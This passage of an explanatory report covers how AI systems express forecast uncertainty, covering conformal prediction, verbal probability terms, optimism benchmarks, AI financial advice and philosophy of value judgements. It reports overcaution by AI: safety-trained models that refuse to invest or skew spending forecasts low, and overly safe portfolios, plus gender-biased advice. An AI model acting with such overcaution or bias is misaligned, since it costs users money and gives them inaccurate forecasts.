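In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for a central estimate and a 95% range for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More reasoning widened the ranges but didn't consistently improve coverage.

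The models' estimates also tended to be too low on some questions. For percentages from an American health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. When estimates are too low, the true values that fall outside their ranges will mostly be above them, so the upper end of the range needs a different correction from the lower end.

### Training a model to output quantiles

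Developers can also replace the part of the model that generates words with one that outputs quantiles. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*. They gave it 200 outputs, one for each quantile level, and trained it with the pinball loss on descriptions and prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats.

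The median of the resulting distribution was off by an average of 17% for Amazon products, 6% for used cars and 21% for boats. A version trained to give only a single price had an average error of 21% on the Amazon products, so learning the whole distribution also improved the central estimate, at least for those products.

Vedula and colleagues' model computes all 200 quantiles from the same internal summary of the text. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, instead add 99 special markers to the end of the text, one for each percentile, and each marker can use different parts of the text. Their example is the wait for an answer to a programming question on Stack Overflow. A popular topic tag suggests a quick answer and complicated code suggests a slow one, so the 10th percentile can depend more on the tag and the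 90th more on the code. The question has a 10% chance of an answer within 15 minutes and a 90% chance of one within 18 hours.

The model also receives similar cases, each with its own spread of outcomes. Across Airbnb prices and Stack Overflow response times, the full method reduced the average error by about 4 percentage points and halved the width of the ranges. But narrower ranges aren't always better. In one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, the markers cut the relative width of the 90% ranges from 7.4 to 3.9, but the score for the whole distribution fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.47 (higher is better).

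The training data can also remove skew. Zhu and colleagues show that if each case has several outcomes and the developer trains every quantile only on the median of those outcomes, the model learns how medians vary and loses the tails. Suppose a repair database listed only the median of 25 jobs for each type of fault. A model trained on that database would learn an 80% range of about 8.0 to 12.5 days for faults like the one in the running example, instead of 4.1 to 24.5 days.

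Cleaning the data carries a similar risk. Vedula and colleagues used another language model to remove about 100,000 Amazon listings with implausible prices, and kept 530,000. A check found no bias, and people agreed with more than 94% of the model's judgements. A less careful filter on repair times could delete the genuinely long repairs along with the typing errors.

Each of these trained models handles only one kind of question, and even the smallest price dataset had 8,000 training examples. A chain of garages could build such a model for repairs, but a general chatbot would need another method for most of what people ask it.

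### Widening the range with past errors

A system with a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes can correct the range, whichever method produced it. Conformal prediction widens the next range by an amount based on the size of past errors.

Suppose a system said "5 to 15 days" for each of nine earlier repairs, which took 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 25 days. The owner wants an 80% range. For each repair, the system calculates a miss, the number of days by which the outcome fell outside the range. Outcomes inside the range count as negative misses. With *n* past cases and a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the margin is the miss with this rank, counting from the smallest:

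rank = (1 − *α*) · (*n* + 1), rounded up

Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest of the nine misses. Three repairs fell outside the range, by 10, 3 and 1 days, so the eighth smallest miss is 3 days. Widening the range by 3 days at each end gives 2 to 18 days. Epstein and colleagues describe this kind of correction for language models' ranges, with the same margin at both ends.

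To use separate margins, the system ranks the low misses and the high misses separately and allows a 10% chance of a miss on each side. The rank is now 0.9 × 10 = 9, so each margin is the largest miss on that side, 1 day at the low end and 10 days at the high end. The table applies the three ranges to the repair distribution in the running example.

| Correction | Range in days | Finish before it | Overrun it |
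|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 15 | 16% | 28% |
| One shared margin of 3 days | 2 to 18 | 1% | 20% |
| Separate margins of 1 and 10 days | 4 to 25 | 10% | 10% |

Both corrected ranges cover about 80% of repairs. The shared margin adds half of its extra width to the early side, where it is hardly needed, and leaves the owner with a one-in-five chance of an overrun.

The same choice arises when a system starts from a single estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* (2025) describes both options. One takes a quantile of the absolute errors, so the range extends equally far below and above the estimate. The other takes a low and a high quantile of the signed errors, which lets those distances differ. With an estimate of 10 days, the nine repairs have signed errors from −6 to +15, which again gives a range of 4 to 25 days.

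Hobor and colleagues' correction would make even a skewed range symmetric. They divided the size of each error by the width of the model's range, found the margin from those ratios, and built a new range extending equally far on both sides of the central estimate. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. But if the system had given "10 days, from 6 to 16" for all nine repairs, this method would have turned that mildly skewed range into 2 to 18 days.

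Separate margins need more data than a shared margin. For a 95% range, the rank formula requires at least 39 past cases instead of 19. Hobor and colleagues had at most 30 correction cases for each combination of model, reasoning setting and dataset, so they couldn't have used separate margins without pooling their data. Separate margins are also less stable in small samples. If the slowest of the nine repairs had taken 40 days, separate margins would have given a range of 4 to 40 days, while the shared margin would have stayed at 3 days.

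Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, propose a compromise method that penalises asymmetry. Changing the strength of the penalty moves the ranges smoothly between symmetric and asymmetric. They report that allowing some asymmetry can help when data are scarce or when the underlying predictions are biased, as the models' estimates were in the health survey.

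### Letting the skew vary from case to case

Fixed margins of 1 and 10 days would suit the erratic repair but would make the range for a routine, symmetric job lopsided. Marques and Graziadei (2026), in *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction*, let the skew depend on the details of the case. Their range has the form

lower end = *μ* − *r* · *σ* · exp(−*γ*)

upper end = *μ* + *r* · *σ* · exp(*γ*)

Here *μ* is the central estimate, *σ* is the expected size of the error, *γ* is the tilt, and *r* is the conformal correction. When *γ* is zero, the range is symmetric. A range of 4 to 25 days around a central estimate of 10 has a tilt of 0.46, so its upper side is 2.5 times as long as its lower side.

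The method trains three models in turn. The first predicts the outcome, and the second predicts the size of the first one's error. Dividing each error by its predicted size, and keeping the sign, shows whether the outcome was surprisingly high or low. The third model learns to predict that direction from the features of the case, after a transformation that treats high and low errors symmetrically. The system then uses separate past cases to choose *r*.

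Marques and Graziadei tested the method on seven datasets, including house prices, used cars and hourly bicycle rentals. On every dataset, the method gave the shortest ranges on average at 80%, 85% and 90% coverage. At 90%, its ranges were 3% to 18% shorter than those of the equivalent symmetric method, with about the same coverage. The predictions came from random forests, a standard statistical method, so the size of the gain for a language model is unknown.

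Marques and Graziadei compared total coverage and width, and their guarantee applies only to total coverage, so the misses could still fall mainly on one side. Separate margins limit the chance of a miss at each end, which matters more to an owner who wants a high figure that the result has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

### What the guarantee needs

Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In the example, the new repair's miss would then be equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine past misses. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the original range, though Epstein and colleagues point out that a better original range needs a smaller correction.

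The guarantee fails when the new case differs systematically from the old ones. A parts shortage could make every repair slower, or the developer could replace the model with a version that makes different errors. Errors recorded while an epidemic was growing may be a poor guide to errors in forecasts made near its peak, so conformal correction would not reliably have fixed the forecasts that went wrong when a trend changed.

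Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is an average over all cases, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose nine jobs in ten are routine and their ranges have 85% coverage, while the rest are hard to diagnose and have 35%. Overall coverage is 80%, but an owner whose fault is hard to diagnose gets a range that usually misses. This happens because a single margin for every case tends to be too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones, as *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) describes.

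A chatbot may have no suitable record of errors to correct from, because it answers questions on thousands of subjects and is seldom told the outcome, such as how long a repair took.

### Describing the numbers in words

Once the system has a well-calibrated range, such as 4 to 25 days, it still has to put that range into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this step separately in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine language models 100 sets of probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights, and presented the estimates as another AI system's output. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

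Most models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, and GPT-5.4 always did. The researchers also scored calibration, here meaning how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with a penalty for unused phrases and 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates were spread.

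The scores depend partly on how uncertainty is defined. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the estimates instead of their original measure, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. Most of the other models were small. Giving the models ready-made summary figures did not improve the scores, so the models seem to have trouble choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic.

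Neither list had a phrase for skew. A system limited to "likely" and "somewhat uncertain" can't tell the owner that most surprises will be delays, even if it uses both phrases accurately.

The owner may also attach different numbers to the words than the model does. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a human reader assumes about 65%. The study behind the article compared people with models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* that people and models differed significantly on 13 of 17 phrases. They agreed closely on extremes such as "almost certain" and differed most on words for middling probabilities.

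Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give numbers for 11 words and phrases. The models ranked them in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. People also disagree among themselves about the word. Some take it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance. Yet it is a natural word for a worst case, as in "It's possible that the repair will take more than five weeks", which has a 4% chance in the running example.

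People also infer a different risk depending on whether the sentence names the good outcome or the bad one. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues used, the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. "The car is likely to be ready" therefore implies a risk of lateness 15 percentage points higher than "the car is unlikely to be late". For the models, the gap was only about 4 points, so a system could swap one sentence for the other as if they meant nearly the same thing.

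Developers can't fix all this by telling models to use stronger words. A model's words are too weak if it means 80% by "likely" and the owner hears 65%, but they tended to be too strong when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared models' choices with published probability ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4's choices were off by about 8 percentage points on average, but in both directions, so its net overstatement was only about 1 point. Kejriwal suggests that systems give numerical ranges alongside the words, or ask what a person means by a vague term. Software could also put the calculated figures into a fixed sentence, so that the model doesn't choose the words at all.

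### Four sentences for one repair

A numerical forecast can also leave out the skew, depending on which numbers it includes. You can check what a sentence leaves out by looking for a garage whose repairs turn out very differently but which could truthfully use the same sentence. The table does this for four versions of the repair forecast.

| Forecast | What it loses | A different garage that fits the same words |
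|---|---|---|
| "It should take 10 days, give or take 5." | The direction of the skew and the chance of falling outside the range | One with symmetric repair times, where 10% of repairs run past day 15 instead of 28% |
| "The middle estimate is 10 days. There's a 10% chance it takes less than 4 and a 10% chance it takes more than 25." | How long the slowest repairs take | One where the slowest tenth all take just over 25 days, instead of averaging 36 |
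| "One repair in ten takes more than 25 days." | The typical repair and the quick ones | One where the typical repair takes 20 days |
| "It could take more than five weeks." | The probability, the typical repair and the quick ones | The steady garage, where fewer than one repair in 4,000 takes that long, instead of one in 27 |

The one-in-ten sentence gives the owner a usable estimate of the risk, provided that "one repair" refers to similar jobs and not to everything the garage does, including oil changes. Stating only the worst case is the least informative option because almost any garage could say the same thing. Any worst case is also an arbitrary cutoff, since a lognormal distribution has no maximum.

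The three-quantile version keeps the skew and loses the least information, but it can still mislead when outcomes fall into separate groups. If the repair time depends mainly on whether the part is in stock, it may be that hardly any repairs take about as long as the middle estimate. The owner would then learn more from being told how long the repair would take in each case and how likely each case is.

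## Which way AI advice already leans and what that costs

A rule to stress the downside could correct an overly optimistic adviser, but it would make an overly pessimistic one worse. The effect depends on the adviser's directional lean, its systematic tendency to judge good outcomes too likely or too unlikely compared with bad ones. Researchers have looked for this lean in the probabilities that language models state and in the investments they recommend, where it costs money.

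### Two answers that should add up to 100

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as study, business and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but feels less sure of some topics. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%, so the score is

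score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call this score "Skew" and count positive values as optimistic and negative ones as pessimistic. The score is unrelated to the skewness of a distribution.

In the opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. A 15% chance of failure implies an 85% chance of success, which is 15 points higher than the model's direct answer. The score is therefore 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimistic even though 70% sounds hopeful.

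By this measure, 14 of the 16 models leaned optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

These scores don't by themselves show that most AI advisers would benefit from a rule to stress the downside, because the formula treats the estimates of success and failure identically. A model that gave the startup a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would also score −15. A positive score means only that a model tends to give high probabilities to whichever outcome the question names. The table shows this for the six models whose answers Cho and Koshiyama report separately, from a smaller set of runs. The last column averages each model's direct estimate of success with the one implied by its estimate of failure.

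| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score | Success, combining both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

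Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, even though their combined estimates are the same. Haiku's score is positive only because its estimates of failure are high. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this problem for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its score to "joint inflation" of both answers.

For the car owner, the wording of the question would therefore matter more than whether the model is labeled "optimistic" or "pessimistic". The true chance of missing the wedding is 32%. Suppose a model's two answers add up to 110%, as GPT-5.4's roughly do, and the excess is split evenly. The model would give the car a 73% chance of being ready by day 14 and a 37% chance of being late. An owner who asked about readiness would infer a 27% risk, which is too low, while one who asked about lateness would get a figure that is too high. If the answers added up to 92%, like Sonnet's, and the shortfall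 were split evenly, the owner who asked about readiness would infer a 36% risk and the one who asked about lateness would be told 28%. Requiring every system to state the chance of the bad outcome could thus make an "optimistic" model overstate the risk and a "pessimistic" one understate it.

The test also measures only how consistent a model's estimates are, not how accurate, because the scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes. A model could be far too optimistic and still get a perfect score of zero, for example by giving every startup a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure.

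### What changes the answers

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after assistant training (post-training). Scores fell by 6 to 16 points in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. The smallest Qwen model's score moved further from zero, from −12 to −21. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction suited to one model family will suit another.

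When the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points. Cho and Koshiyama compare that drop with the model's score of +10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of its lean toward optimism.

Stating the base rate removed the lean entirely. On 15 questions that included the relevant figure, such as a graduate programme's 25% admission rate, every model repeated the figure. A garage's record of how many similar repairs ran past day 14 would probably help the owner more than an instruction to be careful.

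Other details changed the answers more than the lean did. One encouraging sentence, such as that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in the two models tested, and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some movement is reasonable, since practice results are evidence. But an owner who mentions the mechanic's good reputation may get a noticeably more optimistic forecast than one who doesn't.

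Models may also lean differently in their advice than in their probabilities. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model recommended an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, which the paper calls cautious. But the formula is the same, so these scores mean the models recommended both options weakly, not that they preferred the safer one.

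There is clearer evidence that a model's choices can shift without a similar shift in its probability estimates. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng reports that positive images raised a model's risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on its stated probabilities, which stayed close to the correct values. An audit of only an adviser's forecasts could therefore miss a lean in its recommendations.

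### Safer portfolios than human advisers

King's College London's announcement *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose portfolios for ten fictional wealthy clients. For each client, they chose one of seven portfolios, which ran from low risk and return to high. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. With the most cautious model, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. The researchers found that the extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility.

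The figure for human advisers leaves out their fees. A typical fee of 1% a year would reduce it to about £190,300, and with any fee above 1.03%, the client would do better with even the most cautious model. Some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched them.

In an earlier working paper, *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, with advisers they had surveyed in 2019 and 2020. Some prompts included a human adviser's profile, including age, experience and own investments, and others did not. Each step towards a safer portfolio lowered the expected return by about 1.07 percentage points a year.

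| Source of advice | Average portfolio (1 is safest, 7 riskiest) | Value of 100,000 after 20 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | 230,600 | – |
| GPT-4o, no profile | 3.50 | 222,700 | 3% |
| Gemini, with profile | 3.02 | 201,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, with profile | 2.81 | 192,800 | 16% |
| Gemini, no profile | 2.53 | 181,900 | 21% |

Leaving out the profile moved GPT-4o's advice closer to that of the human advisers and Gemini's further away, so how far a given model leans depends on the prompt.

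The models also distinguished less between clients than human advisers did. Where advisers recommended a portfolio one step riskier, GPT-4o's recommendation rose by only about half a step and Gemini's by less than 0.4 of a step. This matters because some clients can afford a loss much better than others. Shifting every recommendation by the same amount would correct the average but still leave bold clients with portfolios that are too safe, or nervous ones with portfolios that are too risky.

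Human advisers are a questionable benchmark, however. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that advisers who held more shares themselves tended to put more of their real clients' money into shares. The advisers' recommendations for fictional clients averaged 3.68, which corresponds to roughly 49% in shares, while they reported that their real clients held 28%. Even the most cautious AI setting, at 2.53, comes to about 36%. The real clients may have differed from the fictional ones, but the comparison makes it hard to say that the models were too cautious in absolute terms.

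Researchers at the University of Zurich (2025) found a smaller gap when they had bankers, ChatGPT-4 and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, score the risk profiles of ten clients. In about half the cases the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers', and where they did, the difference had little economic impact. As in the King's study, the chatbots varied less than the humans and missed details specific to each client.

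### What the £42,000 leaves out

The evidence that caution cost money is stronger than the evidence that it added little safety. In the working paper, a step towards a safer portfolio reduced ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 percentage points. But Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculated volatility as if the assets moved independently. UK and international shares usually fall together, so this method understates how much safety a client gains by holding fewer of them. At a one-year horizon, the paper's inputs even make the riskier portfolios less volatile than the safer ones, which is implausible as a general rule.

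The wealth figures also come from compounding an average return, so they don't measure the bad outcomes that caution is meant to prevent. To illustrate a fuller comparison, this example uses the average yearly returns implied by the King's figures, 4.27% for the bolder portfolio and 3.24% for the cautious one, with invented standard deviations of 10% and 7%. It assumes that growth follows a lognormal distribution and that each year is independent of the last.

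| Value of £100,000 | Bolder portfolio | Cautious portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, 10th percentile | £91,800 | £94,400 |
| After 20 years, 10th percentile | £121,700 | £122,600 |
| After 20 years, median | £210,600 | £180,700 |
| After 20 years, average | £230,700 | £189,100 |

For a saver who needs the money next year, a cautious choice makes a bad result £2,600 better. After 20 years, the bad results are almost equal because the riskier option's higher average return has had time to make up for its larger swings, so caution mainly costs the saver the good outcomes. The typical cost, measured by the difference in medians, is about £30,000. The difference in averages is about £42,000 because wealth after 20 years is skewed to the right.

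The value of caution depends on when the client needs the money. A 20-year horizon is wrong for some of the fictional clients, who were aged 25 to 74 and included a 45-year-old who planned to retire at 50.

### Riskier portfolios than an index fund

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that advice from language models increases investors' risk. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk, and compared the 270 recommended portfolios with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets.

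The models put more than 93% of their share investments into American companies, compared with 59% in the world fund. More than half of the recommended investments were single shares or actively managed funds, which usually cost more, while the world fund is entirely passive. The models also favoured shares with heavy recent trading. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested later, showed the same general pattern.

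GPT-4o therefore came out as too cautious in one study and too risky in the other, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation. The studies differ mainly in what they counted as risk. The King's study offered only ready-made mixes of assets and counted a portfolio as riskier if it held more shares. Winder and colleagues let the models name any investment and measured concentration, trend-chasing and fees. For investors who wanted little risk, Copilot put more than 46% of the money into funds holding government bonds. Winder and colleagues counted this as a concentration risk, while the King's study would have counted it as caution.

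Both findings can be true of the same advice, because a model may recommend too few shares for a young saver and also choose too many of them from one country. The prompt's request for a table with each product's name and ticker symbol probably also contributed, since it makes a list of well-known companies more likely.

The extra risk did not clearly hurt returns during the 18 months the researchers tracked. Adjusted for volatility, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios performed about as well as the world fund, and only Copilot's did significantly worse. Winder and colleagues attribute this to a boom in technology shares, in which the portfolios were concentrated. That concentration would have increased their losses if the sector had fallen.

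About 95% of the answers already carried a disclaimer, such as advice to do more research or consult a professional. These warnings were not reflected in the numbers, as with the model whose text mentioned the end of hyperinflation but whose forecast left it out. Telling ChatGPT to avoid poor diversification, concentrated holdings and active management did more, reducing the American share to about 80% and trend-chasing to the level of the world fund. But asking it to avoid management fees did not significantly reduce the cost of the recommended funds.

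### Training and the taste for risk

Alignment training, which developers use to make models harmless, helpful and honest, may be one source of caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so someone who cared only about the average would bet all $10. Some models did this every time, while others bet little or nothing.

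Models with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to take less risk. To test whether training was the cause, the researchers further trained several models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. The models stayed cautious even when prompted to enjoy taking risks, and some models trained on all three kinds of answers refused to invest at all.

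Since the bet states its odds, a small stake shows a dislike of risk, not a mistaken belief about the chances. That isn't an error in itself, and many people would bet less than $10. It becomes a problem when the model advises someone with different preferences, or when it affects a forecast. Ouyang and colleagues also had models read companies' calls with investors and predict future spending on things such as buildings and equipment. Light or moderate alignment training sometimes made the predictions more accurate, but heavy training made them consistently too low. A client can reasonably ask an adviser to be careful with their money, but a spending forecast has a right answer, and shifting it to be cautious makes it less accurate.

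These experiments used the researchers' own additional training, which may differ from what companies do before releasing a model. Some newer models recommended more risk than the King's advisers did, which suggests that safety training does not always produce cautious financial advice.

### Advice over a working life

The comparisons so far, with human advisers and a world index fund, don't show whether AI advice would improve on what people already do. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers sent these requests to GPT-5.2, updating the financial details year by year, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

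They compared the advice with life-cycle theory, the economic theory of how people should save and invest to support a steady standard of living. For most people, the advice was closer to the theory than their current behaviour was. If people followed it, more than 99% would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and they would hold a smaller proportion in shares as they grew older. The advice put only a few per cent into each of individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency, far less than the portfolios collected by Winder and colleagues held in single shares and active funds. In its summary, MIT Sloan describes the advice as good over time, and better when people phrase their questions as an academic would.

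Judged by the theory, some of the advice was still too cautious, though more about spending than investing. People who followed it would cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and would spend too little of their savings in retirement. Saving is supposed to prevent these hardships, so stronger warnings about running out of money could make them worse.

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares in response to requests written by women or by people who knew less about finance. When they added a randomly chosen gender to requests that had not mentioned one, the model recommended fewer shares if the added gender was female. This effect of stated gender accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Simulated savers whose requests came from men reached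 retirement with about 5% more wealth than those whose requests came from women. A rule that made all advice more cautious would leave this gap in place and cost people who already get the safest portfolios even more.

### Adding a rule to an existing lean

The working paper's figures give a rough idea of what such a rule could cost. If an instruction to stress the downside moved every recommendation half a step towards the safest portfolio, the expected value of 100,000 after 20 years would fall by about 22,500 for a model that had matched the human advisers. Gemini without the adviser profile was already more than a step safer than those advisers, and its clients' expected value would fall from 182,000 to about 164,000. This counts caution twice, but here the first margin comes from the model's training, and the user may not know it exists.

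The developer can reduce this risk by applying the rule to what the adviser reports, not to what it recommends. The adviser can state the bad case for each portfolio without choosing the safer one for the client. With the invented portfolios above, it might say: "In one year out of ten, the bolder portfolio would leave you with less than £92,000, and the cautious one with less than £94,500. Over 20 years their bad results are about the same. When will you need the money?"

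For probabilities, the developer can have the system estimate the chances of both the good and the bad outcome and reconcile the two answers before the user sees either. In the wedding example, averaging the 73% estimate of being ready with the 63% implied by the estimate of not being ready gives the correct 68%. Real errors will rarely cancel exactly, and averaging can't correct a model whose estimates are consistently too optimistic in both answers. Developers need a record of actual outcomes to detect that kind of lean, and to detect errors in the tails of models' numerical forecasts.

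## Whether stressing the downside is honest

An adviser can mislead someone without saying anything false. "One repair in ten takes more than 25 days" is true of the garage in the running example, but an owner who hears nothing else may conclude that most repairs take weeks. Deception usually requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a language model. But a developer who instructs a model to stress the downside can foresee how people will interpret what it says, so the developer needs to justify that rule even if every sentence is accurate.

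One possible defence of stressing the downside is that experts can't avoid weighing the consequences of error when they give advice. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never makes a claim completely certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

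"The car will be ready by day 14" is a claim of this kind, with a probability of 68%. Suppose a backup lift costs €20. A wedding guest who would lose €1,000 by missing the wedding should arrange the lift if the chance of a delay is above 2%. A shopper who would lose €50 should arrange it if the chance is above 40%. The chance is 32%, so only the guest should arrange the lift. On Rudner's argument, an adviser would have to know which of them was asking before it could say that the car will be ready.

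Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that experts should state the probability of such claims and let other people weigh the consequences of error for themselves, rather than accept or reject the claims. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet treating a pet monkey does. No single verdict can serve both, and applying the doctor's standard to everyone would give the vet the wrong answer.

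The table shows how much more each of the two car owners would pay, on average, by following a verdict or making good use of a probability than by making the best decision.

| What the adviser says | Extra cost to the shopper | Extra cost to the wedding guest |
|---|---|---|
| "It should be ready by day 14." | €0 | €300 |
| "Assume it won't be ready by day 14." | €4 | €0 |
| "There's a 32% chance it won't be ready by day 14." | €0 | €0 |

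If the adviser had to give everyone the same verdict, there would be a good case for the cautious one, because the shopper loses so little by following it. But the adviser can state the probability instead. Jeffrey also mentions deciding each case separately. A scientist publishing a paper can't do that for every reader, but a chatbot can ask each user what they would lose by waiting.

Jeffrey criticizes the minimax rule, under which people choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it, the shopper would pay €20 for the lift to avoid a possible €50 loss, even if the chance of a delay were only 1%. Jeffrey calls this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it amounts to treating nature as an intelligent opponent. Jeffrey accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right, but says we lack an account of when it is.

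### Whether hedging avoids the problem

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that an expert who says the chance is 32% has accepted that figure, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept claims about probabilities either, but he listed Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for the view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal.

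Rudner's objection matters for AI advisers because their estimates may rest on little evidence. Suppose 8 of the garage's last 25 similar repairs took more than 14 days. The estimate is then 32%, but the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The wedding guest can ignore this uncertainty because the whole range is above the guest's 2% threshold, but it matters to the shopper, whose 40% threshold lies inside the range. So even the decision to mention that a probability is uncertain can depend on the stakes.

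*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests weakening a claim until it is no longer in serious doubt. Experts can give a range, show how the answer changes under different assumptions, or say only what the evidence has not ruled out. If the garage keeps good records, the claim "Eight of the last 25 similar repairs took more than 14 days" is nearly certain, and it doesn't depend on how important anyone thinks weddings are.

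Betz takes as his model the IPCC's guidance for its authors, in which the form of a statement depends on how much is known. Authors who can't justify a full probability distribution may give a range or an order of magnitude, or only the direction of an effect. An AI system with unreliable tail estimates could similarly say that long delays are more common than early finishes of the same size, without stating a 90th percentile.

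The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objects that deciding which remaining uncertainties are unimportant "is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that experts can weaken a claim until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic, which anyone can state without weighing the stakes. This works for the statement about the 25 repairs, but the owner asked for a forecast and would have to work one out from that record themselves.

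Even an adviser who hedges carefully has to choose which facts to give. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising the assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. For the repair, the adviser has to decide how extreme a bad case to mention. One repair in ten takes more than 25 days, one in twenty more than 32, and one in a hundred more than 51. All three statements are true, but the last is likely to worry an owner most. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, and the same applies to the 90th percentile.

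Advisers therefore can't avoid every value judgement, but they can avoid many. In *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, Stamenkovic (2023) argues for minimising the influence of such values in science without trying to exclude it. Stamenkovic adds that critics of the value-free ideal haven't satisfactorily answered concerns about people's autonomy and public trust. Betz similarly argues that, in private decisions, people lose some control over their own lives if the findings they rely on contain somebody else's moral assumptions. By this standard, an adviser who could ask about the wedding shouldn't build a guess about it into the forecast.

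### Three ways to stress a delay

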